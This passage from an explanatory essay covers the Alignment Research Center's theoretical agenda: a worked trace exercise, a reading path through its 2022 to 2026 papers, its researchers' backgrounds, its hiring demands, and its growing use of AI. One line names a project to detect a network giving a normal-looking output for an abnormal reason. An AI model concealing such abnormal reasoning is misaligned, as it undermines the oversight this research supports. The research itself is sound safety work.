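The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which is 0, and the sum of squares is n. The answer is therefore 4n + 4.

The last problem shows why the 2026 algorithm can keep only the trace of the covariance matrix when K = 1. If every diagonal entry of M were 1, the answer would be 8n + 4. The extra 4n comes from the trace. Without the trace, every entry of WMWᵀ shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. Harmonic decomposition, which splits an array into its traces and a remainder whose traces are all zero, extends the argument to higher odd values of K.

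After stage 2, a reader can follow the main text of the 2022 paper and most of the 2024 one. Stage 3 prepares a reader for the 2025 conjecture, stages 4 and 5 for the main text of the 2026 paper, and stage 6 for its supplement. The textbook for stage 6 mostly averages over random weights, which physicists call an annealed average, whereas Wu and colleagues estimate a quenched average, for one particular network.

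Small numerical checks help with the papers as well as the exercises, because they quickly expose slips in the printed formulas.

### The people and their fields

Nine people wrote the 2022, 2024 and 2026 papers. Most of the information below about their training comes from MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page of mentor profiles for an AI safety fellowship programme.

At least four of the nine come from theoretical computer science. Paul Christiano has a doctorate in it from Berkeley and worked on fast algorithms for network flows before turning to AI. Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis at Columbia was on algorithmic Bayesian epistemology and includes a chapter on heuristic estimators for circuits. Victor Lecomte did doctoral research at Stanford on computational complexity. Andrea Lincoln, of Boston University, studies fine-grained complexity, which compares the exact running times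 that different problems require.

Two of the researchers come from pure mathematics. Jacob Hilton has a doctorate in set theory from Leeds and worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback before joining ARC. George Robinson was a doctoral student in algebraic number theory at Oxford. Robinson has since left ARC and hopes to lead a group in London working on the same agenda.

Michael Winer is a statistical physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Wilson Wu previously worked on interpretability, including compact proofs about neural networks. Gabriel Wu, who studied rare outputs with Hilton, is a different person. Mark Xu was ARC's only researcher besides Christiano at the end of 2021, the year Christiano founded it.

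Computer science has shaped the questions most. It supplied circuits as a test case, the #P-hardness proofs, and the idea of stating the no-coincidence conjecture in terms of an efficient verifier. The distinction between quenched and annealed averages comes from physics, as do diagrams much like those in the 2026 proofs. Cumulants and regression come from statistics. These papers use few theorems from set theory or number theory, so Hilton and Robinson probably drew more on their general mathematical training than on their specialities.

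Nine people are a small sample, and nearly all of them worked at ARC, which deliberately recruits from these fields. Their backgrounds therefore partly reflect ARC's hiring and do not show that other backgrounds would be less useful.

### What the work asks beyond coursework

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began to emphasise theoretical training in 2023. In *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, it explained that its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and it welcomed people with relevant backgrounds even if they had never worked on AI alignment. In a later hiring notice, ARC also asks for a strong theoretical background and counts practical experience of machine learning as a bonus. Most of the team first joined as visiting researchers, typically for about ten weeks, and ARC sets a much higher bar for people who want a permanent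 post straight away.

ARC asks its fellows for mathematics at the level of a strong undergraduate at a leading university. It also requires the ability to do productive research "in the absence of formal problem statements", which courses rarely teach. According to MATS, ARC's researchers spend much of their time looking for the right formalization of a problem, or working on problems whose exact goal is unclear. Some of the projects on offer are philosophical, such as working out how to use heuristic arguments to detect that a network has produced a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason.

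In 2024 Christiano and colleagues gave up accuracy as a definition after testing it on the permanent. ARC tried three other settings for its no-coincidence conjecture before choosing reversible circuits. Someone preparing for this work could practise by proposing a seventh property for heuristic estimators and looking for the smallest example where it fails.

Once a problem has a definite form, the daily work looks more familiar. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a statistical physicist's account of a two-week visit in December 2025, compares ARC to a university computer science group, with regular meetings to clear obstacles. The visitor knew of ARC's reputation for abstraction but found the problems "astonishingly concrete". People spent much of the day arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. ARC gave the visitor small projects that suited a physicist and fitted its agenda.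 This is one visitor's impression, and ARC had presumably picked problems that someone could start on within two weeks.

### How AI changes the demand

At first, ARC tentatively accepted expressions of interest from engineers who wanted to automate its research, but it had no timetable for hiring any. By August 2026 it was advertising for an automation lead. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work. For now, this means that researchers rely heavily on AI assistance. The new lead would build better tools, make ARC's use of AI more systematic, and secure access to models and computing power.

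AI systems have done well on related problems that are precisely stated, such as approximating permanents and the White-Box Estimation Challenge. In both cases people had already defined success, which nobody has yet done for heuristic estimators in general.

Christiano warns that even when AI is speeding up most other work, its conceptual research may remain "slop" that only looks good in the short term, which would make human judgement more of a bottleneck. If he is right, researchers will need to do fewer long derivations by hand, but they will still have to recognise when a correct theorem answers the wrong question. ARC is still looking for such people, and Christiano's post announced another round of hiring for researchers within a few months.
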